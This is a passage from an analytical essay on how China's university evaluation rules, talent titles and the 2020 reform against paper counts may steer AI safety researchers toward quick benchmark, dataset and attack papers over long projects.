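| Changjiang young scholar | About 38 | 200 | 100,000 yuan a year for three years |
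| Foundation, Category A | 45 (men), 48 (women) | 400 | 4 million yuan over five years |
| Foundation, Category B | 38 (men), 40 (women) | 600 | 2 million yuan over three years |
| Foundation, Category C | 35 (men), 40 (women) | More than 20,000 | 300,000 yuan over three years |

The Changjiang money supplements the holder's salary, while the foundation's money pays for research. Category C grants are too common to count as a talent title, or "hat", but a young academic without one may struggle at a contract review. The successful applicant at Wuhan had a Category C grant, under its old name.

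Universities nominate candidates for Changjiang titles, and the ministry has experts review them. For Categories A and B, applicants choose their own subject, specialists assess their past achievements in basic research and their plans, and finalists present their work to a panel. These awards put more emphasis on past achievement than ordinary project grants do, so a good idea with no results yet is unlikely to win Category A, though it may win an ordinary grant.

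Because of that emphasis, an age limit also acts as a deadline for getting papers accepted. Under the 2025 rules, a man applying for a Category B award must be under 38 on 1 January of the year he applies, so a man born in June 1990 can last apply in March 2028. A woman born on the same day can apply until March 2030. If the man submits a paper to NeurIPS in May 2027, he will have a decision by September, and if he submits one to ICLR that September, he will have a decision early in 2028. A decision on a paper submitted to ICML in January 2028 will come too late for his application.

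Suppose he also joined a university in 2022 on a six-year contract. His tenure review and his last Category B application then fall in the same year. An experiment that needs until 2029 would finish too late for both, so he would probably do better to publish something smaller first. A researcher who already has the talent title, or who became a professor at 30, can more easily take on an experiment that long.

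American tenure is a rough guide to what to expect, since publication there peaks just before the decision. The comparison no longer holds after the decision, because a tenured American has no further job to win, while someone who gets Category B at 37 can start preparing for Category A. The pressure for visible results may continue until the holder's mid-forties. But Category A provides five years of funding for a subject the holder chooses, which is about as good a basis for a long project as the Chinese system offers.

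A title can also change the terms of employment. Xu noted that universities sometimes combine selection for a talent programme with the job appointment. Li and Luo (2019), in *Labour Relations of University Teachers in the New Era*, described "high-level" outside recruits who negotiated annual salaries, while existing colleagues stayed on the ordinary pay scale.

### Cash for papers

Quan and colleagues traced cash rewards for papers back to Nanjing. The rewards lasted about three decades, until the central government banned direct payments in 2020.

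Cash and contracts reward somewhat different behaviour. A payment per paper has no deadline, so someone with a secure job could work on one problem for six years and lose only the bonus. An assistant professor who does that on an up-or-out contract may lose the job. Cash did give authors a reason to split one result into two papers if both qualified for payment. It probably had less influence in AI than in chemistry, because many of the schemes paid for papers in SCI-indexed journals.

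Shu and colleagues described how publishing in a small group of elite journals also led to large grants and rapid promotion, sometimes to dean or even university president. With those rewards available, a bonus of a few thousand yuan can't have been the main reason to publish.

### Why universities want papers and titled staff

Universities set these targets partly because they are evaluated themselves. The education ministry's agency grades each discipline on its teaching staff, student training, research, and social service and reputation. Taking part is voluntary, but the fourth round, in 2016 and 2017, covered 7,449 disciplines at 513 institutions. Xu reported that a university's grades in that round were closely associated with its chances of entering the Double First-Class programme. Some universities merged weak disciplines or withdrew them before an evaluation, so academics can lose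 their department over a low grade.

Disciplines can lose their place in the programme. In 2022 the government removed or publicly warned 16 disciplines at 15 universities. Researchers disagree about how much publication counts matter in these decisions. Xu quoted official rules that stress originality and rely on representative works, whereas Shu and colleagues identified the number of international publications as a key requirement for admission. The rules may have changed faster than evaluators' habits. Either way, Category A is a national grant as well as a title, so its holder helps the department's grade even if evaluators don't count titles.

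International rankings give universities another reason to reward papers and citations. The Shanghai Ranking, which began at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2003 to compare Chinese universities with the world's best, uses only quantitative measures. It counts Nobel prizes and similar awards, highly cited researchers, papers in Nature and Science, and papers in the SCI and its social-science counterpart, then adjusts for staff size. Tsinghua rose from the 201–250 band in the first edition to 26th in 2022.

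Computer scientists have their own university ranking, CSRankings, which academics in the field run. It credits universities for their current faculty's papers at selected leading conferences. On 21 January 2026, Peking University celebrated its results in Wu (2026), *PKU Dominates in Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 CSRankings*. The university ranked first in AI and computer vision, and its faculty had published 165 papers in machine learning alone. Chinese institutions held the top eight places for AI.

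The announcement also praised individual academics for how many papers they had published. Thirteen had each published more than ten at leading conferences, and Wu named five of them with their totals. Zhang Shanghang was first with 19. Yang Yaodong, whose group works on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), was third with 14. The article did not describe any of the papers or their findings.

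The announcement is better evidence of what Peking University likes to advertise than of how it decides promotions, though young colleagues presumably read it too. Nothing in it suggests that the university judged Yang's tenure or pay on those 14 papers, and the university's own promotion procedure relies on outside letters and a small set of representative works. A high count also doesn't mean that Yang's group avoids long projects, since a professor with many students can publish often while some of them work on one problem for years.

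### The case for these systems

Up-or-out began partly as a defence against favouritism. Liu and Wang traced it to eighteenth-century Harvard, which limited how long junior teachers could stay because colleagues kept renewing their appointments out of kindness. They saw it as a remedy for "academic inbreeding" in Chinese universities, in which departments hire and protect their own graduates. A fixed term forces a decision that a department might otherwise put off for decades.

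The old argument for the SCI was that counting papers protects people without patrons, and it applies to that decision too. Someone working on a new subject such as AI alignment may have no senior colleague who understands it, but the committee can see from five papers at respected conferences that specialists elsewhere thought the work worth publishing.

Supporters of up-or-out also argue that secure jobs protected people who had stopped doing research. Wu Jiang, a former head of the Chinese Academy of Personnel Science, told Legal Weekend that up-or-out kept universities from supporting mediocre staff. Conference papers at least let other researchers test the results. When someone works for years without publishing, a committee has to guess whether the project is difficult or has failed. This argument has some merit even in safety research, where a published attack on a chatbot can be more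 useful than an unfinished theory of why chatbots are vulnerable.

The protection against favouritism is weaker in practice than in principle. According to Liu and Wang, all four contract staff who won early permanent posts at Wuhan had taken their bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees there. The Intellectual found that all five people promoted from the temporary ranks of a science school at another university had doctorates from that university. Neither source gave the share of home graduates among the unsuccessful candidates, so the pattern can't establish bias, but candidates may have needed both the papers and the connections.

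## What did the 2020 reform change, and did universities follow it?

In late January 2020, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine published Chinese scientists' early findings on the new coronavirus. Many people in China were furious that foreign journals had published evidence of human-to-human transmission before local doctors heard of it. Shu and colleagues thought this anger set off a reform that officials had been discussing for years. On 17 February, the science ministry issued 27 measures against judging research by papers alone. The next day, the science and education ministries told universities to stop relying on SCI counts.

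The pandemic probably explains the reform's timing better than its content. The ministries did not mention it in either document. They cited instructions from the Party and government leadership in 2018 and 2019, and the joint document repeated Xi Jinping's call to end the "five onlys", the habit of judging people and schools solely by scores, admission rates, diplomas, papers or titles. Five national bodies had made a similar appeal in 2018, but Shu and colleagues saw no significant change afterwards. This time the ministries supplied detailed rules.

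### The science ministry's measures

The science ministry's *Measures to Eliminate the "Only Papers" Orientation in Science Evaluation* (关于破除科技评价中“唯论文”不良导向的若干措施, 2020) mostly concern evaluations by national bodies. They cover national research programmes, major laboratories, central government institutes, national prizes and a talent programme. Only a few of the 27 measures apply to how a university treats its own staff.

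For basic research, the ministry told evaluators to judge representative works instead of full publication lists, and it limited the number of works for each kind of evaluation.

| Under evaluation | Most representative works allowed |
|---|---|
| Basic research project | 5 |
| Entry for the national natural science prize | 5 |
| Young or mid-career research leader | 5 |
| Research team | 10 |
| National or state key laboratory | 20 per evaluation period |
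| Central institute for basic research | 40 per evaluation period |

Evaluators are not allowed to award points for the number of representative works or for a journal's impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite its recent articles. In principle, submitting one work instead of five should not lower a researcher's score. This rule could help researchers on long projects more than anything else in the document. But reviewers may still find it hard to ignore the difference between one paper and five. The successful lecturer at Wuhan University could have submitted only five of his 21 SCI papers, but he would still have had four more than a colleague with one.

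The ministry also wanted at least a third of the representative works a researcher submits to come from journals published in China, "in principle", which means at least two out of five. This applied only to the submitted works, though Shu and colleagues described it as applying to all of a researcher's papers. It suits AI badly because a researcher's best five papers may all be from international conferences.

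For applied research, by contrast, the ministry told evaluators not to treat papers as the main basis for judgement, and barred programme managers from asking applicants to list their publications at all. It wanted evaluators to judge new technologies, products, software, scientific data and technical reports instead. A tool for testing AI models could therefore count without a paper, if the programme managers classified the project as applied.

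Under the 2020 reform, national programme funds may be used to pay publication fees only for representative works and papers the ministry considers high-quality, and may not be used to reward publication. A fee above 20,000 yuan needs approval from the institution's academic committee. The ministry also told universities and institutes not to link bonuses to the number of papers or their impact factors.

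The ministry threatened to summon the leaders of institutions that disobeyed, criticise them publicly and order corrections. It would also bar those institutions from using national programme funds for publication fees until they complied. That last penalty is mild, since an institution would keep its grants.

### "Must not" and "should not"

The joint document, *Opinions on Regulating the Use of SCI Paper Indicators in Universities* (关于规范高等学校SCI论文相关指标使用 树立正确评价导向的若干意见, 2020), deals more directly with hiring, promotion and degrees. The ministries told the Double First-Class universities, especially those the education ministry runs itself, to revise their rules and report back by 31 July. Other universities only had to follow the document in a way that suited their circumstances.

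SCI indicators here include paper counts, citation counts, impact factors and rankings based on them. The ministries objected more strongly to some uses of these indicators than to others.

| Use of SCI indicators by a university | The ministries' instruction |
|---|---|
| Allocating resources directly by them | Must not |
| Rewarding people or departments directly for them | Must end |
| Making them a precondition for hiring | Do not |
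| Using them as the direct basis for promotion | Do not |
| Setting numerical targets for departments or staff | Should not |
| Making them a condition of graduation | Should not |

So the ministries advised against paper quotas but did not ban them. An education ministry official explained the difference in *Breaking "SCI Supremacy" in Universities* (破除高等学校论文“SCI 至上” 树立正确评价导向, 2020), a set of answers to journalists. The ministries used "must not" to prohibit incentives that encouraged people to chase papers for gain. "Should not" left universities some freedom, because they differed in discipline and level of development.

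Applying this to students, the official said the ministry opposed a rigid publication requirement for a whole university, but thought advisers and departments in some basic disciplines could reasonably make their own demands as part of research training. This left plenty of room for the local rules that many students face, so the Peking adviser's rule and the Lanzhou laboratory's do not necessarily defy the ministry.

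The ministries also set different rules for different kinds of research. In basic research, they accepted papers as the main output but told evaluators to judge them by their originality and scientific value rather than by the journals that published them. They told evaluators not to use papers as the only criterion in applied research, and generally to ignore them in defence research and in work on bringing inventions into use.

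The official said reviewers would still look at papers. The ministry wanted good ones, but objected to treating an American index as a measure of quality. In the official's view, citation counts showed how much attention a paper attracted, and highly cited papers were often on fashionable topics.

### Conferences escaped

Little of this concerned the venues that computer scientists cared about most. The joint document is about SCI journals, and the two ministries did not mention conferences or the CCF list in it.

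The science ministry's measures did discuss conferences favourably. They encourage three kinds of "high-quality" paper: those in Chinese journals with international influence, those in leading international journals, and those presented at top conferences in China or abroad. Evaluators may treat the research behind any of these papers as a high-quality result and give it up to 10% extra weight if it has some academic influence, up to 30% if it leads its field forward, and up to 50% if it is already in use and makes a major contribution to the economy, society or national security.

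The ministry left the choice of conferences to each institution's academic committee and asked it to keep the list short. The China Computer Federation (CCF) had already ranked computing conferences, so a computing department's committee could adopt the A-ranked ones as its top conferences. Credit for C-ranked conferences would be harder to defend, since the CCF itself describes them only as important.

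A computing department could therefore drop its SCI requirement, keep awarding three points for a NeurIPS paper, and comply with the letter of the joint document. It would still be judging papers by where they appeared, which the ministries had told evaluators of basic research to stop doing. But the ministries described that practice in terms of journals, and the science ministry had separately approved extra credit for top conferences, so a dean who wanted to keep the CCF list could cite an official text.

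The reform may even have made the list more useful. Once a department could no longer justify requiring two SCI papers, requiring two papers in A-ranked venues would have been an obvious replacement. No count of departmental rules before and after the reform establishes how often this happened. The reform cannot be why departments began grading conferences, because some of the rules that use the list, including Tsinghua's own version from August 2019, are older than the reform.

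### The October plan and talent titles

In October 2020 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the *Overall Plan for Deepening Education Evaluation Reform in the New Era* (深化新时代教育评价改革总体方案, 2020). It covers kindergartens through universities and carries more authority than a ministry document. The leadership gave officials five to ten years to make visible progress and until 2035 to complete the new system.

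For university researchers, the plan extended the earlier restrictions beyond the SCI. Universities must not link performance pay or rewards to how many papers or projects researchers have or how much grant money they hold. That wording would cover conference papers too. The plan also told universities to use representative results, explore evaluation over longer periods, and consider team as well as individual achievements. People with major theoretical advances or technical breakthroughs may apply for senior posts without meeting a requirement for papers.

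A researcher with a five-year experiment needs to be evaluated over a longer period. But the leadership only told universities to explore longer evaluation periods, without saying how long they should be or who should get them. An assistant professor whose contract ends in 2028 therefore can't assume that the university will wait until 2030 to evaluate the work.

The leadership was stricter about talent titles. Under the plan, universities and funders must not make a title a condition for a project, promotion or prize, and application forms must not have a box for listing titles. Pay should depend on a person's contribution and must not follow simply from a title. Evaluators of university disciplines must also stop judging academic quality by titles. They must credit an achievement to the institution named on it even if its author moves, which reduces what a university gains by hiring a famous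 professor from a rival.

At a meeting that month, the Party's personnel department promised a campaign against direct links between titles and pay, hiring or projects. A deputy science minister said people should not be able to collect one title after another. The titles remained, although the science foundation's new names make its awards sound more like ordinary grants. Removing the box for titles from an application form doesn't conceal much either, since most specialists know which of their colleagues have won them.

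In December 2020 the education ministry issued separate rules for the humanities and social sciences, with ten "must nots". One prohibits universities from making journal papers the only standard for a degree. The wording in the February document was only that universities should not make SCI indicators a condition. The December rules would apply to a student of AI governance in a law school, but a student working on language model safety in a computing school would come under the February document.

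### What the provinces and universities did

The two ministries left most of the detail to others. Shu and colleagues tracked how all 31 provincial-level governments responded over the next twelve months. Fifteen of their science departments simply forwarded the ministries' documents. The other 16 issued their own, but Shu and colleagues found that these just restated what the ministries had said and offered no alternative to SCI counts.

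For example, Fujian's science department kept the ministry's title for its own measures, dated 20 April 2020, and used nearly the same wording for the opening and the instructions on basic research.

This is good evidence that provincial officials had no new system ready, but weak evidence about whether universities changed. The education ministry had asked the Double First-Class universities to revise their rules and report through their own supervising authorities, so a university could have changed its promotion procedure regardless of what its province did. Establishing whether universities did so would require comparing their rules and checking whether committees follow them.

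Liang, Zhao and Li, in *Responding to the new research assessment reform in China*, took up the first part of that task by analysing documents on how universities put the national policy into practice. They called the universities' responses "hybrid actions", and drew on theories about organisations that have to satisfy conflicting demands. In this case, universities must stop rewarding counts, but national competitions and international rankings still reward universities for them. Because the study relied on documents, it can't show how promotion committees vote.

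Shu and colleagues also described a way around the ban on cash rewards. A university scores each SCI paper, adds up the scores at the end of the year and converts the total into salary. They argued that this was still allowed because the ministries had prohibited only direct payments for individual papers. That is a fair reading of the joint document, but the scheme appears to violate the science ministry's ban on any link between paper counts and bonuses, and the October plan's ban on linking paper counts to performance pay.

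Shu and colleagues cited a 2017 study by Quan and colleagues, published three years before the ban, as their source for the scoring scheme. The practice already existed, and a university could have used it to avoid the ban, but the citation does not show that any university adopted it for that reason.

Old habits are easier to find in universities' publicity. The science ministry told institutions not to promote their publications excessively and discouraged them from featuring paper counts in publicity. The joint document also told universities not to advertise rankings that depend mainly on SCI papers. That instruction doesn't cover CSRankings, which doesn't use the SCI. But Peking University's announcement of its 2026 CSRankings results included paper totals for named professors, which is the sort of publicity the science ministry had discouraged.

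In September 2022 eight national bodies, including both ministries, acknowledged in their *Work Plan for Pilot Reforms of Scientific Talent Evaluation* (关于开展科技人才评价改革试点的工作方案, 2022) that the reform had stalled. They wrote that new standards had not properly replaced the old ones, and that evaluation methods, resource allocation and employers' own systems had not changed enough. They chose Shanghai, Shenzhen, Nanjing and three provinces to try new arrangements and asked for detailed plans by mid-December. The national plan for 2026 to 2030 again calls for an end to judging people by papers, job titles, degrees and awards alone, which suggests that the leadership does not think the pilots solved the problem.

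### More papers than before

If universities had really stopped rewarding papers, researchers might have written fewer. Several observers expected this in 2020. A paper in a series from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science forecast a considerable fall in Chinese submissions to SCI journals, especially of low-quality "filler" papers. Researchers told Nature Index that they welcomed the policy but that it could make Chinese science less competitive (*China bans cash rewards for publishing papers*, 2020).

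Shu and colleagues counted a record 590,649 Chinese papers published in 2020 in the Web of Science, the database that includes the SCI. This is weak evidence of whether universities followed the reform, because many of those papers came from research that began, and in some cases ended, before the ministry issued its document in February, and researchers were still going to publish the results.

The later figures are more useful. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) used Scopus, another large database of publications, and found that China's annual output grew from about 604,000 publications in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025. The paper calls this a 54% increase, but 54% is the growth as a share of the 2025 total. Measured from 2018, output rose by about 117%. Publications without a foreign co-author grew even faster, from about 464,000 to 1.08 million.

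The quality of Chinese papers, as measured by citations, did not fall. *The Securitization of Science* compared citations with the world average for papers of the same field and year, where 1 is average. Publications by authors based only in China rose from 0.849 in 2018 to about 1.01 in 2025. Quality may have improved because universities stopped rewarding weak papers. The score could also have risen if Chinese researchers, who now write a much larger share of the world's papers, tend to cite each other.

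So the forecast of a large fall in output was wrong, at least for publications as a whole. The reform may still have had an effect that other changes obscured, since China had more researchers and more research money in 2025 than in 2018, and databases add journals every year. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many papers Chinese academics would have written under the old rules. The figures also combine every science, so rapid growth in one type of paper could hide a fall in another.

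The reform's effect on publication fees might be easier to isolate. In 2018, Chinese institutions published 89,165 papers in open-access journals, which are free to read and usually charge authors. Shu and colleagues estimated the cost at 165 million dollars. They calculated that between 58,769 and 83,961 of those papers appeared in journals below the top quarter of a standard ranking, and so might not qualify for reimbursement under the science ministry's rules. They thought the rules could reduce the world's output of open-access papers by 14% to 20%. But the ministry restricted only national programme funds, so authors could still pay with other money, and it let each institution decide which journals were "high-quality".

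### What the reformers were trying to do

Shu and colleagues concluded that the 2020 documents looked "more like a communication exercise to appease public anger" than the start of serious reform. Shu told Times Higher Education (*China's promised research reform 'little more than PR exercise'*, 2022) that senior administrators had little reason to change the system because they had won promotion partly through the number of papers their institutions published and their international rankings.

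Li Tang, who studies science policy at Fudan University, told the same publication that the government wanted to reduce "abuse" of the numbers and was not trying to discourage international publishing as such. On this view, the rise in output does not mean the reform failed. She expected Chinese academics to continue publishing abroad because they want colleagues to read their work.

Li Tang's reading fits the texts better, since the education ministry official had said in the first week that the government was not against papers. Shu is more convincing about implementation, where the 2022 admission supports him. A government can sincerely want to end a practice without giving universities a workable alternative.

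Within months of the reform, Zhang and Sivertsen (2020) supported its aims and welcomed the freedom it gave universities in *The New Research Assessment Reform in China and Its Implementation*. But they thought the ministries had underestimated how much national help universities would need, including a shared database of research, an agreed list of journals and common procedures for peer review. Universities had about five months to adapt without these. That September, Chen Yunwei and Zhang Zhiqiang (2020) similarly wrote, in Chinese, that the hardest part of the reform was building a replacement for the old system.

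Reading papers takes far longer than counting them. If every application to the science foundation in 2022 had included five representative works, reviewers would have had nearly 1.5 million to read. Zhang and Sivertsen doubted that specialists needed to read individual papers at every level of the system. They suggested that universities use expert judgement to evaluate individuals, while national agencies use statistics to assess whole institutions. Young researchers would then not be judged directly by counts, although a dean whose department depends on the statistics might still pass the pressure on to them.

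They also worried that a university's internal reviewers would favour their friends, and suggested adding external reviewers, including some from abroad. Peking University partly does this by using outside letters.

An essay in *University Weekly* (大学周刊, 2020), a Chinese newspaper supplement, went further and blamed how the government distributes money. Ministries fund universities through many competitive projects, and they need simple indicators to choose the winners. As long as that continues, the essay argued, targeting one indicator will not solve the problem. Computing is an example, since it has its own indicator in the CCF list.

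### A doctorate without a thesis

Since the *Degree Law* took effect on 1 January 2025, universities have been able to let doctoral candidates defend "practical results" instead of a thesis. The option is mainly for professional doctorates, which prepare people for practice in fields such as engineering. A candidate might present a new machine or piece of software, and the panel would judge whether it was an innovation.

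An engineer who builds a system for testing chatbots could in principle earn a doctorate this way. But the law does not stop a university from requiring papers for an ordinary academic doctorate in computer science, and employers may still want a publication list from a graduate whose university did not require one.

### The Academy stops ranking journals

The Chinese Academy of Sciences began ranking journals in 2004, and its four-tier ranking became the most influential in China. On 27 March 2026 the Academy's library announced that it would no longer update or release the ranking. Fang Xu, in *China's Journal Reclassification Reform*, described this as permanent, which makes the 2025 edition the last.

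Xu is deputy director of the Academy's research evaluation centre and presented the decision as part of the national reform. By her account, the ranking was meant to correct the crude practice of comparing impact factors across disciplines with very different citation habits, but it later encouraged the belief that a paper is as good as its journal. Ending it would push evaluators towards peer review and representative works, though Xu expected universities to use "flexible transitional benchmarks" in the meantime.

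On 24 March, three days before the Academy's announcement, a private organisation called Xinrui had released a ranking that could serve as a benchmark. According to a blog post on the *2026 Xinrui Journal Ranking* (2026新锐期刊分区表), it covers 22,299 journals and the proceedings of 15 computing conferences. The post compares the new tiers with those in the Academy's 2025 edition, for researchers choosing where to submit. Fifteen computing journals had risen to the top tier and 13 had dropped out of it. The Journal of the ACM, one of the most respected journals in theoretical computer science, had fallen from the second tier to the third.

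A department whose rules refer to the Academy's tiers can now keep using the 2025 edition, adopt Xinrui's, or ask its committee to read the papers. It is too early to know which option most departments will choose. The change matters less to AI researchers who publish at conferences, since the CCF issued a new edition of its own list the same month.

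## Why would these rules favour benchmark, dataset and attack papers?

The 2020 reform left the CCF's grades in place, so an AI researcher at a Chinese university often still needs papers at particular conferences before a degree course or an up-or-out contract ends. If a department gives credit by venue, a NeurIPS paper that took two months counts as much as one that took two years. Reviewers reject most submissions, including some good ones, so anyone who must publish before then needs several attempts. There is a major deadline every few months, so researchers with short projects can make those attempts.

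These rules would push researchers towards quick projects in any part of AI. They would push safety researchers towards benchmarks, datasets and attacks only if those papers are quicker to produce and easier to get accepted than the alternatives. Nobody appears to have tested whether that is true for safety researchers, in China or elsewhere, so the argument remains an inference.

### Five deadlines a year

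Researchers who work on machine learning or language models can choose from five A-ranked conferences each year. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists the conferences' deadlines by CCF grade.

| Conference | Paper deadline in 2026 | Latest acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | 5 January | 19% |
| ICML | 28 January | 27% |
| NeurIPS | 6 May | 25% (2025 meeting) |
| AAAI | 28 July | About 18% |
| ICLR | September | 27% |

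ACL (2026) accepted 2,296 of more than 12,148 submissions for its main programme, and ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661. Authors quoted the AAAI figure from their decision letters for the January 2026 meeting. Computer vision researchers can also submit to CVPR, which takes papers in November. It accepted 4,089 of 16,092 this year, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026).

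ACL accepted another 2,163 papers for *Findings*. An author elsewhere might be content with a *Findings* paper, but a student under a rule like the Lanzhou laboratory's would have a reason to decline the offer and submit to another conference.

A paper rejected by one conference can soon be submitted to the next. ICLR announced its decisions on 22 January 2026, and ICML abstracts were due the next day, with full papers due on the 28th. A listing site's page for *ICML 2026* dates ICML's decisions to 30 April, and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set its paper deadline for 6 May. An author could therefore have been rejected twice and submitted a third time between late January and early May.

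Six days is enough to reformat a paper and answer one complaint. A team with a benchmark can add two more chatbots to its table in that time, but a team that trained fifty models to study how they learn to hide information can't train another fifty if a reviewer doubts the first set.

Authors also do not have to wait for a rejection before trying another conference. ICLR (2026) reports that authors withdrew 5,042 of its 19,525 valid submissions. Reviews came out on 11 November, so an author with bad reviews could withdraw the paper and submit it in January to ACL or to ICML, which does not allow papers under review elsewhere. ICLR did not say how many authors did this. It accepted 39% of the papers that stayed in until a decision, well above the rate for all submissions.

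These turnarounds may get tighter. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027* (Huang, Mairal and colleagues) gives ICML's next deadline as 22 January, the same day of the year that ICLR announced its last decisions. ICLR has also begun to limit submissions. For its 2027 meeting, each author can submit at most 20 papers, and "new authors", a category based on publication record, can submit only one. A first-year student may therefore be able to submit only one paper there, but can still submit to the other conferences.

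The odds matter more because reviewers do not reliably pick the best papers. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs said that growth had made reviewing noisier. Submissions had risen from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and the conference had to recruit more people who had never overseen reviews there. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, said that the supply of good reviewers had grown much more slowly than the number of papers. NeurIPS measured the noise in 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. With that much luck involved, it makes sense to resubmit a rejected paper almost unchanged and to have several papers under review at once.

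### What each kind of paper takes

A benchmark can be cheap to produce. If a team asks twenty chatbots 5,000 questions each, it gets 100,000 answers. At 500 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, that is 50 million tokens, which would cost $500 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. The team only needs to be able to send the models questions, and it doesn't have to train anything. A few students can split up the question writing and finish in a few months. Scoring the answers costs extra, especially if people do it, but another chatbot often does a first pass.

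Reviewers can open a benchmark, read some questions and see whether the scores separate good models from bad ones. They will find it harder to tell whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. A chatbot that refuses 95% of the dangerous requests in a benchmark may be safe, or it may have learned to recognise that style of question.

Dataset papers need more labour. Labelling 100,000 chatbot replies as harmful or harmless, at half a minute each, would take 833 hours, which is about five months for one person or a week for twenty. Getting a second opinion on each reply would double that. But the work is predictable, so a supervisor can plan it backwards from a deadline and be certain of having a dataset at the end. Showing that the dataset improves a model takes some computing power, usually to adjust an existing open model that anyone can download.

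Benchmark and dataset papers have had their own track at NeurIPS since 2021. The track received 1,820 submissions in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, and 84% of the papers it accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets, according to NeurIPS. Accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as other NeurIPS papers. They are full papers, so the CCF's exclusion of workshop papers and demonstrations doesn't obviously apply to them, although a department could decide otherwise.

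NeurIPS doesn't require papers in this track to introduce a new model or outperform earlier work, which removes one of the usual hurdles. Authors must make their data available to reviewers without a personal request, and their code too if the main product is something like a benchmark suite. Even with this access, 11% of the 155 reviewers who answered a survey about the 2025 round had judged the paper without looking at the data.

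NeurIPS has since made it harder to publish quickly assembled datasets in the track. It renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets for 2026 and warned that releasing a large body of data without explaining what claims it can support would not be enough. The track is also open to negative results and studies of why existing benchmarks fail. Some of that work is slow, so the track now has room for a two-year critique of benchmarks as well as a benchmark built in three months.

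An attack paper may need only one or two people and a few months. Computing costs and the access required vary: some attacks work on any chatbot that accepts questions, while others require a model's internal numbers. The result is easy to state, for example that the model answered in 80% of trials when it should have refused. Reviewers can judge this from a few examples and a table, and the authors don't have to explain why the model failed. A developer may fix the fault, or another team may publish it first, so an author with a working attack has a strong reason to meet the next deadline whatever the university's rules are.

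By contrast, a long project in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, requires access to a model's internal numbers, which limits researchers to open models or ones they train themselves. Training fifty small models costs more than questioning twenty large ones, and nobody knows beforehand whether the fifty will show anything. The work depends on one or two people with unusual skills, and extra students may not speed it up. The researchers might conclude that a particular group of internal signals makes the model conceal what it knows. A reviewer with a few hours can check whether that explanation fits the paper's examples but will struggle to check whether it holds for others.

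Theory needs almost no computing power, but it is hard to review. A proof may run to thirty pages of appendix, and a reviewer must either work through it or trust it. ICML lists theory, interpretability and safety among its topics, so researchers can submit all of this work there. But COLT, the specialist conference on learning theory, whose reviewers are best able to read such proofs, has only a B in the *CCF评级AI方向整理* transcription.

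A long project is also more exposed to changes in the CCF list, such as IJCAI's fall to a B this year.

### A hypothetical student

A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive to choose short projects might be. A student with 24 months left can submit either four short projects, each with a 25% chance of acceptance, or one long project with a 40% chance. The 25% is close to current acceptance rates. The 40% is invented, on the assumption that two years of work produces a better paper, and it includes the risk that the project yields nothing to submit.

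The chance that all four short papers are rejected is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 32%. The student therefore has a 68% chance of at least one acceptance, compared with 40% for the long project.

If every paper counts, the four short projects produce one accepted paper on average and the long project produces 0.4, so the long paper must be worth 2.5 times as much as a short one (1 ÷ 0.4) to match them. If only the student's best paper counts, short acceptances after the first add nothing. The chance that at least one short paper is accepted is 0.68, so the long paper needs to be worth only about 1.7 times as much as a short one (0.68 ÷ 0.4).

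The credit given for a venue rarely reaches either figure. Under the Jiao Tong security department's points system, a paper at a C-ranked conference earned a third as much as one at an A-ranked conference. If the odds of acceptance stayed the same, a long project aimed at an A-ranked conference would earn more points than short projects aimed at C-ranked ones, but not more than short projects aimed at NeurIPS.

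Judging people by a few representative works is closer to counting only their best paper, so it weakens the incentive to choose short projects but doesn't remove it. A limit of five works doesn't affect a student who has at most four papers, so this student gains only if reviewers ignore how many papers were submitted and are willing to rate one paper as worth nearly twice as much as another.

The example assumes that each project gets one submission, that every short paper has equal value, that one rejection doesn't make another more likely, and that the long project produces nothing publishable along the way. The time allowed is the most interesting thing to change. With six more months, the student could complete a fifth short project or submit the long paper a second time, again with a 40% chance of acceptance.

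| Time allowed | Chance of at least one acceptance, short projects | Chance of acceptance, long project | Break-even value if every paper counts | Break-even value if only the best counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 68% | 40% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 30 months | 76% | 64% | 2.0 | 1.2 |

An extra half-year helps the long project a great deal, because most of its disadvantage came from having a single attempt. If only the best paper counts, the long project's paper now needs to be about 20% better than a short project's, and many two-year projects surely produce one that is. On these numbers, a university that wanted more long projects would do better to combine representative works with a later review date than to adopt either measure alone.

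### Where the argument is weak

Some benchmarks take too long for a student to build between January and May. For *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues hired specialists in biology, physics and chemistry to write questions and check one another's. The published set had just 448 questions. Skilled people from other fields, who could search the web, spent more than half an hour on each question and got only about a third right.

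Attack papers can also be important. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that they could make ChatGPT reveal passages from its training data, including a stranger's contact details. This mattered to anyone whose details were in the data. The researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

Theory and interpretability work can also be quick. A short proof that some safeguard cannot work in every case might take a few weeks. In an afternoon, a student can train a simple classifier on an open model's internal signals to test whether those signals differ between true and false statements. Many interpretability papers begin with an experiment like this.

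These rules probably favour work that people can publish in instalments. A group that wants to know why models deceive their users could work for three years without publishing. If it instead published a test for deception in the first year, a study of one small model in the second and the general explanation in the third, its members would have much less to fear from a contract review. The benchmark would then be a step in the long project. The rules do harm when a question yields no useful partial results, or when the group gets credit for the test and never reaches the explanation.

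Conferences put some limits on splitting work into many small papers. ICML treats other submissions by overlapping authors as prior work, so if a team splits one result into two papers for the same conference, reviewers may decide that each adds too little to the other to accept. Crowding also makes quick topics less attractive. If thousands of students choose them, reviewers see many similar papers and the chance of acceptance should fall. A student who knows that may prefer a slower problem with fewer rivals.

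### Research on pressure and risk

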